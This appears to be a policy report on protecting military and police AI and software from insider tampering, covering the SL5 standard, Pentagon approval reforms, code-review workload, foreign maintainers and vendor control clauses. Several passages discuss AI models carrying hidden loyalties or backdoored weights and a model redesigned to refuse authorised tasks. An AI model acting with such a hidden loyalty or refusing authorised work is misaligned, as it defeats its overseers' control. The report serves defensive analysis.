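Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed level of protection for AI companies against the world's most capable intelligence services. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of the standard, written for a non-profit task force that wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The standard is voluntary, but an army could write parts of it into its contracts.

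Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models in isolated areas called weight enclaves. Only tested and signed code could run there, and engineers could not type in and run new code directly. Two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, would have to approve critical operations on the weights. The company would enforce this technically, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers. Two authorised people would also have to be present in the secure rooms at all times.

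Other parts of the draft mainly address theft. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data would make copying the weights out of an enclave very slow, but it would not stop an insider from altering them in place. The rules on signed code and double approval are more useful against that, as long as the second person understands what they are approving.

The draft also allows code that has not had full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves, so that AI models can run research experiments quickly. If the results of those experiments shape the next model, an insider might influence that model without entering an enclave. A company would need to control what passes from the experiments into training as carefully as it controls the enclaves.

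### Limits that bind executives

Senior executives are the hardest people to restrict. Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They call for particular scrutiny of executives but propose no specific rule to bind them. Thiergart and colleagues would give every job a sensitivity level. That should include the chief executive's job, though they do not say so. They would also let a company's own security chief certify its secure facilities, though they list whether this provides real assurance as an open question.

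A binding rule would bar anyone from changing the weights alone, whatever their job title. It would also stop an executive from removing the rule or replacing the second approver at will. One way to do this is to give an outside body a share of the signing key. For a military model, the army could hold one share and the company another, so that neither could release an update alone. This would stop a rogue chief executive from secretly sending the army a new version, but would offer little protection if the company and the army's leaders worked together.

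### What remains undeveloped

Banerjee and Aarne's main approaches are securing the infrastructure, checking the data, auditing the models and controlling them in use. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped. Many of the security measures would also slow engineers down, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them.

Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in SL5. They want companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, but say today's methods would not stop a sophisticated adversary. They doubt private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips do not meet all the draft's security requirements, and chipmakers need years to design new ones. They also leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI for a later version of the draft, even though they expect AI models to do much of the research inside these secure networks.

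## Reviewing software that is updated every few weeks

Two-person review, independent testing and split signing keys all take time, but the US military is trying to shorten the time between writing software and using it. Its older security process was designed for systems that changed little between inspections. Drone software and commercial AI models may now change every few weeks.

### The older path to approval

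Before a Pentagon system can run on a military network, a senior official must accept its security risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). From 2014 the department used the Risk Management Framework to make that decision. Staff rated how much harm a system failure would do, chose security controls from NIST's catalogue, then installed and documented them. An assessor tested the controls and listed the remaining weaknesses, and the official read the file and decided whether to sign. An ATO typically lasted up to three years, though a major change could require a new assessment.

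Getting an authorization to operate under the Risk Management Framework often took many months and sometimes more than a year. The Department of War now faults the framework for static checklists, manual work and assessments that captured only a "snapshot in time". The process did require someone other than the builders to examine the whole system before it ran. But it gave little protection against a maintainer who altered the software a month later, because only the team's ordinary code review checked that change.

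### What the faster processes keep and drop

The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway, created in 2020, requires programs to deliver usable software within about a year and then release updates at least annually. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for buying software.

A continuous authorisation to operate (ATO), which the Pentagon defined in 2022, lets a team release updates without seeking a new authorisation each time. The team must first show that it monitors its security controls constantly, can respond to attacks as they happen, and builds software through an approved pipeline, the chain of tools that assembles, tests and releases code.

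As acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington launched the Software Fast Track in 2025. Under her plan, vendors would supply a list of their software's components, along with security evidence checked by an outside assessor. AI tools would then help officials review the evidence.

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its old framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. The new construct has five phases, running from design to operations. Sivesind (2025), in *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*, describes the main change as a move from periodic checkpoints to continuous checks. The Department of Defense's *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* lists automation and continuous testing among its principles.

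| Reform | Kept | Automated | Dropped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acquisition pathway | Testing and security duties | Much routine testing | The long requirements process used for ships and aircraft |
| Continuous ATO | An official who accepts the risk and can withdraw approval | Monitoring and routine scans | A new authorisation for each major update |
| Software Fast Track | Security evidence and an outside assessor | Much of the first reading of the evidence | Manual review by government staff |
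| Risk management construct | Security assessment and a decision about risk | Monitoring and much of the evidence gathering | Reliance on periodic inspections and long checklists |

Continuous monitoring can be better than an inspection every three years. It might reveal within minutes that an engineer has restored their own access rights, as Schulte did at the CIA. But a scanner mainly checks for known flaws and forbidden settings, and usually cannot detect whether anyone authorised a drone's new behaviour. Separation of duties applies here too, so the engineers who release software should not be able to edit the scans or alerts.

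Continuous monitoring also cannot be taken for granted. GAO questioned officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The office that promotes responsible AI across the Pentagon had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

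### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo that puts speed first (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest AI models to the military within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline will be a primary criterion for choosing future models, so a company that wants more time for military testing could lose business.

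Hegseth lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. The under secretary for research and engineering is to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The memo does not define imperfect alignment. The phrase could cover a model that sometimes misunderstands instructions, which soldiers may be able to work around, or a model with a secret loyalty, which they may never notice. Thirty days is little time to look for such a loyalty, especially if testers need the developer's training data. But the thirty days start at public release, so a company could give military testers access before then.

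The memo requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy AI. It also requires measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions, but no comparable measure of security failures or faulty updates. A program manager therefore has a stronger reason to release early than to delay.

### Why speed matters in war

The war in Ukraine gives the best evidence for Hegseth's view. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit about 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, it hit about 6%. A year-long approval process would be too slow against an enemy who adapts in six weeks.

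Software updates can also restore a system quickly. When Russia jammed Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in 2022, the company updated its software and had service working again by the next day, according to Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare. Tremper thought the US government would have taken much longer. Engineers who can make such updates could also use them to disable or alter the network just as quickly.

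Delaying software updates is dangerous even when no enemy is jamming equipment. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It disrupted hospitals across England because many computers did not have the fix. An army that holds every security patch for a full review to stop insiders could leave its machines open to outside attackers.

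These examples justify fast repairs to systems under attack, such as a specific fix for a jammed drone. They are weaker evidence for a rule that every new AI model should reach the force within 30 days, since an office assistant can usually run on last month's model.

### Rules that a board can waive

Most large organisations need a way to make exceptions to their rules, but the Barrier Removal Board answers to an official who also receives the monthly reports on speed. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers, set an end date for them, or consult the people who wrote the rules it waives. If the board grants the same waiver every month, it in effect abolishes a safeguard without anyone announcing a new policy.

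Coup plotters could avoid a control by having a friendly official lawfully waive it. A leader planning a self-coup could appoint the officials who grant these waivers.

Congress could write some rules into law so that the board could not change them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require records of how systems choose targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass.

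Meanwhile, the department is preparing for many more autonomous weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's organisers plan to discuss the powers it needs with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass a law, they wrote, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers.

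### The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09

The review that the Senate committee wants to protect comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by about 3 September) and then review it every year. The Pentagon had not published a revised version by early December, though it may have completed one.

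Senator Ruben Gallego had already objected to the short deadline in a June letter to Hegseth, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such incidents. The Small Wars Journal (2026) lists respect for the chain of command among the aims of the update. That would help against a maintainer who tries to take command of a weapon, but not against an unlawful order from the top.

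The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) already has fairly detailed rules on software changes. After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must test further changes to check that critical safety features still work. They should use automated tools whenever feasible. A new operating state, such as a new mode of searching for targets, needs its own tests. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system.

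Senior officials must also approve a change, before formal development and again before fielding, if the algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved earlier. The directive gives no numerical threshold. A team could make 20 small updates, none of which seems substantial, and end up with a very different weapon. To prevent this, reviewers should compare each release with the version that senior officials last approved as well as with the previous release.

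The senior review does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools or most weapons whose targets an operator selects. Targeting software that only advises people can therefore fall outside it, and CSIS wants to close this gap. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Because slow updates can be unsafe, the directive requires developers to show, before fielding a weapon, that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A good revision would keep that requirement and define more clearly which changes trigger a new review.

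### Cuts to the operational test office

The directive gives much of the responsibility for testing after updates to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by roughly half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

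The military services still test their own weapons, so halving the office did not halve all testing. But each service wants its programs to succeed, and the central office was a check on that. With 46 people, it is less able to examine test plans or decide which updates need another trial. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request then proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wanted to give it new duties for autonomous weapons. Missed faults may take years to appear, so the full effect of the 2025 cuts is not yet clear.

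### How many people it takes to read a release

Suppose the hypothetical force releases software every week, with 40,000 changed lines in each release. A reviewer who reads 200 to 400 lines an hour needs 100 to 200 hours to read one release. If two people must independently review each line, the work takes 200 to 400 hours, which is the full working week of five to ten people.

The slower rate is more realistic. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed hundreds of programs written by developers on a training course. They found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, but even at that rate the developers caught only a little over half of the defects. The developers were checking their own work, which nobody had sabotaged, and finding a hidden flaw in someone else's flight software is probably harder.

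Few people can read code carefully for 40 hours a week. If each reviewer reads for 20 hours a week at 200 lines an hour, the force needs 20 reviewers. Having that many, a tenth of its 200 engineers who can change code, is expensive but possible.

AI-written code could make reviewing these updates impossible. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, compared teams by how much they used AI. Heavy use correlated with 98% more completed code changes, changes that were 154% larger on average, and reviews that took 91% longer. The first two figures may not apply to the same teams. If they do, heavy use correlated with about five times as much code (1.98 × 2.54).

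| Weekly release | Changed lines | Hours for two reviewers at 200 lines an hour | Reviewers needed at 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Five times as much code | 200,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Half the engineers would then spend half their time reading code. Coding models have improved greatly since Faros AI collected its data, so an estimate of fivefold growth may be too low.

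*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026. Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and give it the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. They must also record which models they used, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. These rules are sensible, but they do not provide the people to do the reviews. A tired engineer can approve a change without understanding it, and the record will look the same as if the engineer had reviewed it carefully.

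AI reviewers can read all 200,000 lines, and a force should use them. But they miss many flaws, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's tests on Airbnb's code showed, so human reviewers need to spend their limited time on the most dangerous changes.

### CrowdStrike: one update, 8.5 million machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not receive a correction over the network, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, which in some cases took several days.

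It was an accident. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, but sent files of this type to all customers at once. These files defined the threats the program looked for. An automated checker should have rejected the faulty file, but the checker had a bug. The company later began releasing these files in stages too, and gave customers more control over when to install them.

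An army could make the same mistake by reviewing program code carefully but doing few checks on target lists, settings or an AI model's instructions, any of which can change what a weapon does. The case also shows how much damage a saboteur with permission to release updates could do before anyone reacted.

### Staged releases, rollback and selective review

In a staged release, the force updates a few machines first and waits before updating the rest. Staging would probably have limited the CrowdStrike failure to few computers. It works less well against an insider whose change stays inactive until a certain date or command. The order also matters, because the first group might include the units that guard the capital. Someone other than the release engineers should choose the groups, and no single unit's machines should all update at once.

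Staged releases also conflict with urgent repairs. A force under attack may have to skip the waiting period, and an insider could invent an emergency to skip it too. Two people from different chains of command should approve any emergency release, and a full review should follow within days.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, can undo damage quickly if the machines still work and can receive instructions. A crashed computer or a drone out of radio contact may need a technician. An attacker could also use rollback to bring back security flaws that engineers have since fixed. Machines should accept only a short list of earlier versions, and restoring one should need the same approvals as installing a new one.

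The third remedy is to reserve full human review for changes that affect command and targeting. If these make up 5% of the weekly release, two people must each read 2,000 of the 40,000 lines, which takes ten hours at 200 lines an hour. The other 38,000 lines would get automated checks, AI review and a lighter human check.

The time saved in review depends on sorting the changes correctly. Engineers should not classify their own changes, because a malicious insider would label a harmful change as routine. Even an honest engineer may misjudge which code is dangerous. The XZ Utils backdoor was hidden in a compression program. The force would need to design its systems so that routine components cannot reach command and targeting functions, then test that separation regularly. In older systems, the components may be too interconnected to separate.

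Selective review helps little with a new AI model, because replacing the weights can change all of the model's behaviour at once. If the model contributes to command or targeting, the force should treat every replacement as a major change. It can run the old and new models on the same recorded missions, investigate any differences in their answers, and keep the old model available. These tests might not reveal a hidden loyalty, and the 30-day rule may leave testers only a few weeks to look for one.

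## Relying on foreign and contractor maintenance staff

Code review and split signing keys work only if the force knows who is writing, checking and signing its software. Contractors do much of that work, and some of their engineers live abroad. A force that depends on contractors may not know who is changing its systems, and may be unable to fight for long if they leave.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

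The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted to sell the department cloud computing, but many of its engineers were in China, India and the European Union. About a decade ago, the company began using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, many of whom worked for staffing companies. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica exposed the arrangement in July 2025.

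An engineer abroad would briefly describe a job, such as updating a firewall or installing a fix, and supply the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's cloud, so they ran there without the engineer ever logging on. The cloud held the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

Many escorts were former military personnel whom the staffing companies had chosen for their active clearances. One escort told ProPublica they trusted the engineers to mean no harm, "but we really can't tell". A project manager who helped hire escorts around 2016 says they warned Microsoft that the pay was too low to attract people who could spot trouble.

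Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that the escorts received training, and that an internal process called Lockbox checked requests for anything suspicious. A former vice president who helped develop the scheme said audit logs could reveal problems. Logs help investigators afterwards, but whoever reads them needs the skill the escorts lacked.

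Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that screened staff escort "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention that some of them were foreigners in other countries. Microsoft had hired the outside assessor, Kratos, which denies that payment influences its findings. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had never heard of digital escorts until ProPublica asked about them.

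Within days of the first article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems. Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain those systems, but his department later said that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk if they could view a system but not change it.

In August 2025 Hegseth's office said it had completed a review of foreign personnel at technology companies, but would not describe the actions it was considering. Later that month Hegseth sent Microsoft a "letter of concern", ordered an outside audit and opened a separate investigation into whether the engineers in China had put anything harmful in the code. In December the Pentagon did not answer when ProPublica asked about the status of the audit and the investigation. No findings from either seem to have become public since, and nobody has publicly shown that any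 of the engineers committed sabotage.

### Why the escorts were not a control

The engineer proposed each command and a cleared escort entered it, which resembled two-person control only superficially because the escort lacked the engineer's skill. Escorts who cannot read the commands will spot almost none of the harmful ones. Their clearances make them less likely to help a saboteur on purpose, but they could still do so by accident.

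Under Pentagon rules issued in September 2025, escorts "must be technically qualified" in the system concerned, according to ProPublica. Cloud companies must also log every command, along with the identity and country of origin of the escort and the engineer. Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may do the work.

In December 2025 Congress enacted a ban covering people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban makes sense for China, where the authorities have broad legal powers to demand data and engineers would find it hard to refuse. But it would not stop a disloyal engineer in the United States, and an unqualified escort would be no better at checking that engineer's commands than a foreign engineer's.

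A force could test whether its supervisors are qualified by mixing harmless commands that look dangerous into the ordinary work and counting how many each supervisor questions. A supervisor who questions two out of 40 provides very little protection, whatever their clearance.

### When the maintainers leave

In early 2021, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction reported that without contractor support, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft types would stay effective in combat for more than a few months. Contractors did all the maintenance on its Black Hawk helicopters and C-130 transport planes. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on the older, Russian-made Mi-17 helicopters, but the United States was replacing those with Black Hawks.

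In its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban, the United States promised to withdraw its contractors along with its troops. As the contractors left in 2021, some tried to guide Afghan mechanics by video call. SIGAR reported that only 39% of the Afghan air force's Black Hawks were ready to fly in June, about half the level of the previous two months. The air force collapsed with the government in August.

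The loss of maintenance was only one cause. The Taliban were assassinating pilots, and ground troops needed so much air support that crews flew every type of aircraft well past its maintenance schedule. Still, SIGAR later judged that the withdrawal of US troops and contractors was the single most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces.

Lockheed Martin's technicians maintained Iraq's F-16 fighters, the country's best aircraft, at Balad air base, north of Baghdad. In May 2021 the company withdrew the technicians because militias kept firing rockets at the base. The fleet survived, and Iraqi F-16s later carried out more strikes against Islamic State. But coup plotters who wanted to ground an air force might find it easier to frighten away its foreign technicians than to recruit them.

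A military that depends on foreign maintenance staff can sometimes keep its equipment working after they leave. American technicians left Iran after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran kept some of its F-14 fighters flying for decades by stripping other aircraft for parts, smuggling parts in and making its own. But Iran had years to learn, and the F-14 relied on software far less than a modern aircraft does.

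### Saudi Arabia and the F-35

Saudi Arabia has relied on British and American companies for decades to maintain its combat jets. BAE Systems supports its Typhoons and Tornados, and American contractors support its F-15s. A former BAE employee told Britain's Channel 4 in 2019 that, without the company's staff, Saudi jets would stop flying within two weeks. BAE now employs mostly Saudis in the kingdom, but the air force still needs foreign parts, software and specialists.

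This dependence gives Britain and the United States a great deal of leverage in theory. Neither withdrew the maintainers during the Saudi air campaign in Yemen, despite strong domestic pressure to stop supporting it. Withdrawing them would have meant losing contracts and jobs, and perhaps an ally. A foreign government's threat to ground a customer's air force is therefore more believable when the customer matters less to that government or the two have already fallen out.

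Countries that fly the F-35 depend on the United States for repairs and for the American-run software that manages maintenance and spare parts across the whole fleet. The aircraft also carries mission data files, which help it recognise enemy radars and plan around them. Specialists prepare these files at laboratories in Florida, including two where allied staff work on their own countries' versions.

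In March 2025 the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Some European politicians and commentators then asked whether the United States had a "kill switch" that could disable their F-35s. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, said the switch was more than a rumour, but nobody has produced public evidence of one. The Pentagon's F-35 office said no such switch existed, and Belgium's defence chief said he had no sign of one.

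A kill switch would add little to the power that the United States already has over countries that fly the F-35. If it stopped supplying software updates, parts and mission data, the jets could still take off, but over weeks or months they would become harder to maintain and less able to survive modern air defences. That is too slow to stop a coup overnight but fast enough to affect a war. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, an ally, from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defence system, and kept the jets Turkey had ordered. A determined customer with enough skill and influence can reduce its dependence. Israel, for example, negotiated unusual freedom to install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance.

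Even the US military depends on Lockheed Martin to help maintain its F-35s. GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55% of them could fly and perform at least one of their missions, and that the military lacked technical data it needed to do more of the repairs itself.

### Foreigners as a form of coup-proofing

Rulers have long hired foreigners to protect them from their own subjects. The political scientist Zoltan Barany writes in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (2020) that Gulf monarchies do this partly because they have few citizens to recruit, but also because outsiders have no local following and little prospect of ruling. Bahrain has recruited Pakistanis into its security forces, including during the 2011 uprising. Foreign troops can also defeat a coup, as Cuban soldiers did in Angola in 1977.

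Foreigners brought in to fight sometimes take power themselves. Egypt's Ayyubid sultans bought foreign slave soldiers called Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and founded their own dynasty. The French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew a president of the Comoros in 1978 and then dominated the next president's guard. That president died in a shooting in 1989 while Denard was present, and a French court acquitted Denard of the killing.

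This history is about soldiers, but some of its logic applies to maintainers. Foreign engineers on three-year contracts have no party, clan or regiment to bring to power, and the employer can send them home. That may make them safer for a ruler who fears a coup by local officers. But they have families, careers and legal duties in another country, whose government can tell the company to stop work or pass on information.

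Relying on foreign or contractor engineers therefore reduces a ruler's risk of a domestic coup but makes him dependent on a foreign government or company. This may suit a monarch who trusts the US government more than his own officers. It is less attractive to a democracy, because an engineer with no stake in the country's politics may also have less reason to refuse an unlawful order from its leader.

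### How a force could depend less on its vendors

A force has four main ways to reduce its dependence, and they work best together.

| Option | What the force must obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train its own staff | Years of work alongside the vendor's engineers | Contractors gain little by training their replacements, and trained staff may leave for better pay |
| Buy technical data and repair rights | Manuals, design data, diagnostic tools and permission to use them | The data is of little use without skilled staff |
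| Put source code in escrow | A current copy, held by a third party, of the code and the tools to build it | The copy may be incomplete or out of date |
| Practise without the vendor | Regular exercises with all of the vendor's staff and connections cut off | An exercise cannot reveal problems that take longer than the exercise to appear |

In the United States, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for development. If the government paid for all of it, it normally gets unlimited rights to the technical data. If the government and the company shared the cost, the government can usually use the data for its own purposes, including giving it to a rival contractor. If the company paid, the government generally gets much narrower rights, and for commercial software it usually accepts the ordinary commercial licence. Companies develop general-purpose AI models mostly at their own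 expense, so the Pentagon starts from a weak position. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* calls the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring these rights in military AI "conflicted".

Weak repair rights also cause delays. Elle Ekman, then a Marine Corps captain, wrote in 2019 that Marines in Japan had to ship engines to contractors in the United States for repair. In April 2025 Hegseth told the Army to seek repair rights in its contracts. Both houses of Congress included such rights in their drafts of the next defence law, but negotiators removed them in December, after industry groups argued that the rights would expose companies' intellectual property.

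The force should also test its source code escrow by building each release from the escrow copy and checking that it matches the version in use. An AI model's weights would let the force keep running the current version, but to retrain it, the force would also need the training data, the training code, a great deal of computing power and people who know how to use them.

Training local staff carries a political risk for the ruler that the table leaves out, because each citizen who replaces a foreign maintainer is one more person with both domestic loyalties and access to the software.

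### NSPM-11 and its vendor clause

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

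Read literally, the word "capability" sets a very high standard, because agencies would have to remove a company's technical ability to interfere. A company that signs a promise never to disable a system could still do so. The government could then sue or cancel the contract, but neither would immediately restore the system.

The memorandum relies mainly on the threat of lost business. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to one year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. These limits are stricter than those on the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. But the requirement to end contracts covers only repeated conduct, and a single act of sabotage at the right moment might be enough for a coup.

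The clause covers companies and adversaries but not government administrators, who may have the same technical power. It also does not specify which official may approve a change.

### What enforcing the clause would take

Enforcement is easiest when a vendor delivers a finished model and someone else runs it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes such an arrangement. Anthropic supplied a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and, once the model was in use, could not access it, alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. To change the model, Anthropic had to train and deliver a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon would test before approving.

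That removes most of the developer's power over the current version, but the cloud company that runs the servers still has power over it, and that company is also a "commercial entity" under the memorandum. The developer could also build a restriction or hidden loyalty into the next version. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a redesign that made a model refuse authorised tasks.

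A service that the vendor runs itself is much harder to protect. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage over parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if the report is wrong, a company that operates a satellite network is able to switch it off, whatever its contract says.

For software that a force runs itself, serious enforcement would include at least these steps:

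- The software would run on machines that the government controls, with no remote accounts for the vendor and no need to contact the vendor's servers for a licence.
- Machines would reject any update that lacked the government's signature, even if it carried the vendor's.
- Independent staff would regularly compare the fingerprint of the running model with that of the approved version.
- Testers would cut a copy off from the vendor for several months and also run it with the clock set forward, to find licences or certificates that expire.
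- The force would keep a second supplier's system ready to take over.

The government would also have to divide its signing keys carefully. Suppose a release needs signatures from any k of n custodians, and the vendor employs v of the n custodians. The vendor can release software alone if v ≥ k, and can block every release if n − v < k. If a release needs three of five signatures, the vendor can do neither if it employs two or fewer of the custodians.

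One safeguard against a self-coup is to require both the army and the company to sign every update, so that the company can refuse to sign an unlawful one. But the company could also use that veto to withhold an urgent repair, and the memorandum arguably forbids a vendor from having such power. If the government removes the veto, three of its own custodians can release any update they like.

None of these steps would reliably find a hidden trigger in a model's weights, and they cannot make a vendor keep working. Drone software that cannot adapt to new jamming may fail within weeks, even if nobody has tampered with it.

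### What has happened since June 2026

The Pentagon has made the most visible progress in adding suppliers. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By then the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Reaching that point took more than six months after Hegseth's order in February, although the work on Maven moved sooner. Having several suppliers protects a force from a sudden shutdown only if a replacement is already installed and its users know how to operate it.

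In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz support much of the memorandum's approach but see gaps. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent testing. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust this White House to respect the limits it has set for itself.

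There is less public evidence of progress on the vendor clause itself. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. On 20 October the Pentagon issued contract templates for AI, but they implement an earlier order on truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Harper's account, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), mentions no term against disabling or altering a system. Standard testing methods were due at the White House by about 3 October, and officials may have finished them without publishing them.

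A bipartisan Senate bill would require new reports from large AI contractors and give them voluntary security guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But contractors may soon find it harder to answer lawmakers' questions, because on 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. They must also withhold any communications that officials say executive privilege protects. If a vendor's engineers received a suspicious request to change a military system, Congress might have to overcome White House objections to learn about it.

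## Controlling vendor access to police surveillance systems

The Pentagon is a large enough customer to insist that a vendor lose all access to a model once it is running. Police departments can rarely do that. The United States has more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies, and nearly half of its local police departments have fewer than ten officers. A few companies supply their cameras and software and store their data. Staff at those companies can often see the same data as the police and can sometimes change it.

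Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, makes licence-plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and use AI to identify the plate, make and colour. It has about 7,000 police customers (*Clocking Flock*, Security Management) and more than 120,000 cameras (Capelouto, *Flock tightens guardrails*, 2026). In December 2025 the cameras helped investigators trace the gunman who had killed two people at Brown University. Flock retrains its plate-reading models every week, so an error or deliberate tampering in one update could affect thousands of departments within days.

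### What the FBI requires

The main US rule is the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), which covers everyone with access to criminal justice information, including vendors' employees. According to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Personnel Security Screening*, the agency must check a person's fingerprints against state and national records before they get unescorted access to unencrypted information. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *Personnel Security Requirements* also cover people who can only reach the devices that hold the data, such as a technician who repairs a server but never opens a file.

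Contractors' employees must also sign a standard security addendum that binds them to the policy. The FBI can inspect a contractor's premises without warning, according to Knox Systems' *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors*.

These checks are much shallower than a security clearance, and they say nothing about how someone with a clean record will use a camera.

The policy also excludes much of the data that vendors hold. It covers criminal justice information, which mainly means data from the FBI's systems, such as criminal histories and lists of stolen cars. Video of a swimming pool usually falls outside that definition, so a vendor's sales staff could watch it without violating the policy.

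The FBI conducts formal audits only every three years, according to its *CJIS Security Policy Resource Center*, and state agencies audit local departments on a similar cycle. Auditors can also use outdated rules. The FBI updated the policy in June 2026, and the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists a duty to document who can access the systems that process, store or transmit the data. Yet until the end of March 2027, Texas auditors will use a version that predates December 2024, according to Texas DPS's *CJIS Policy & Documents*.

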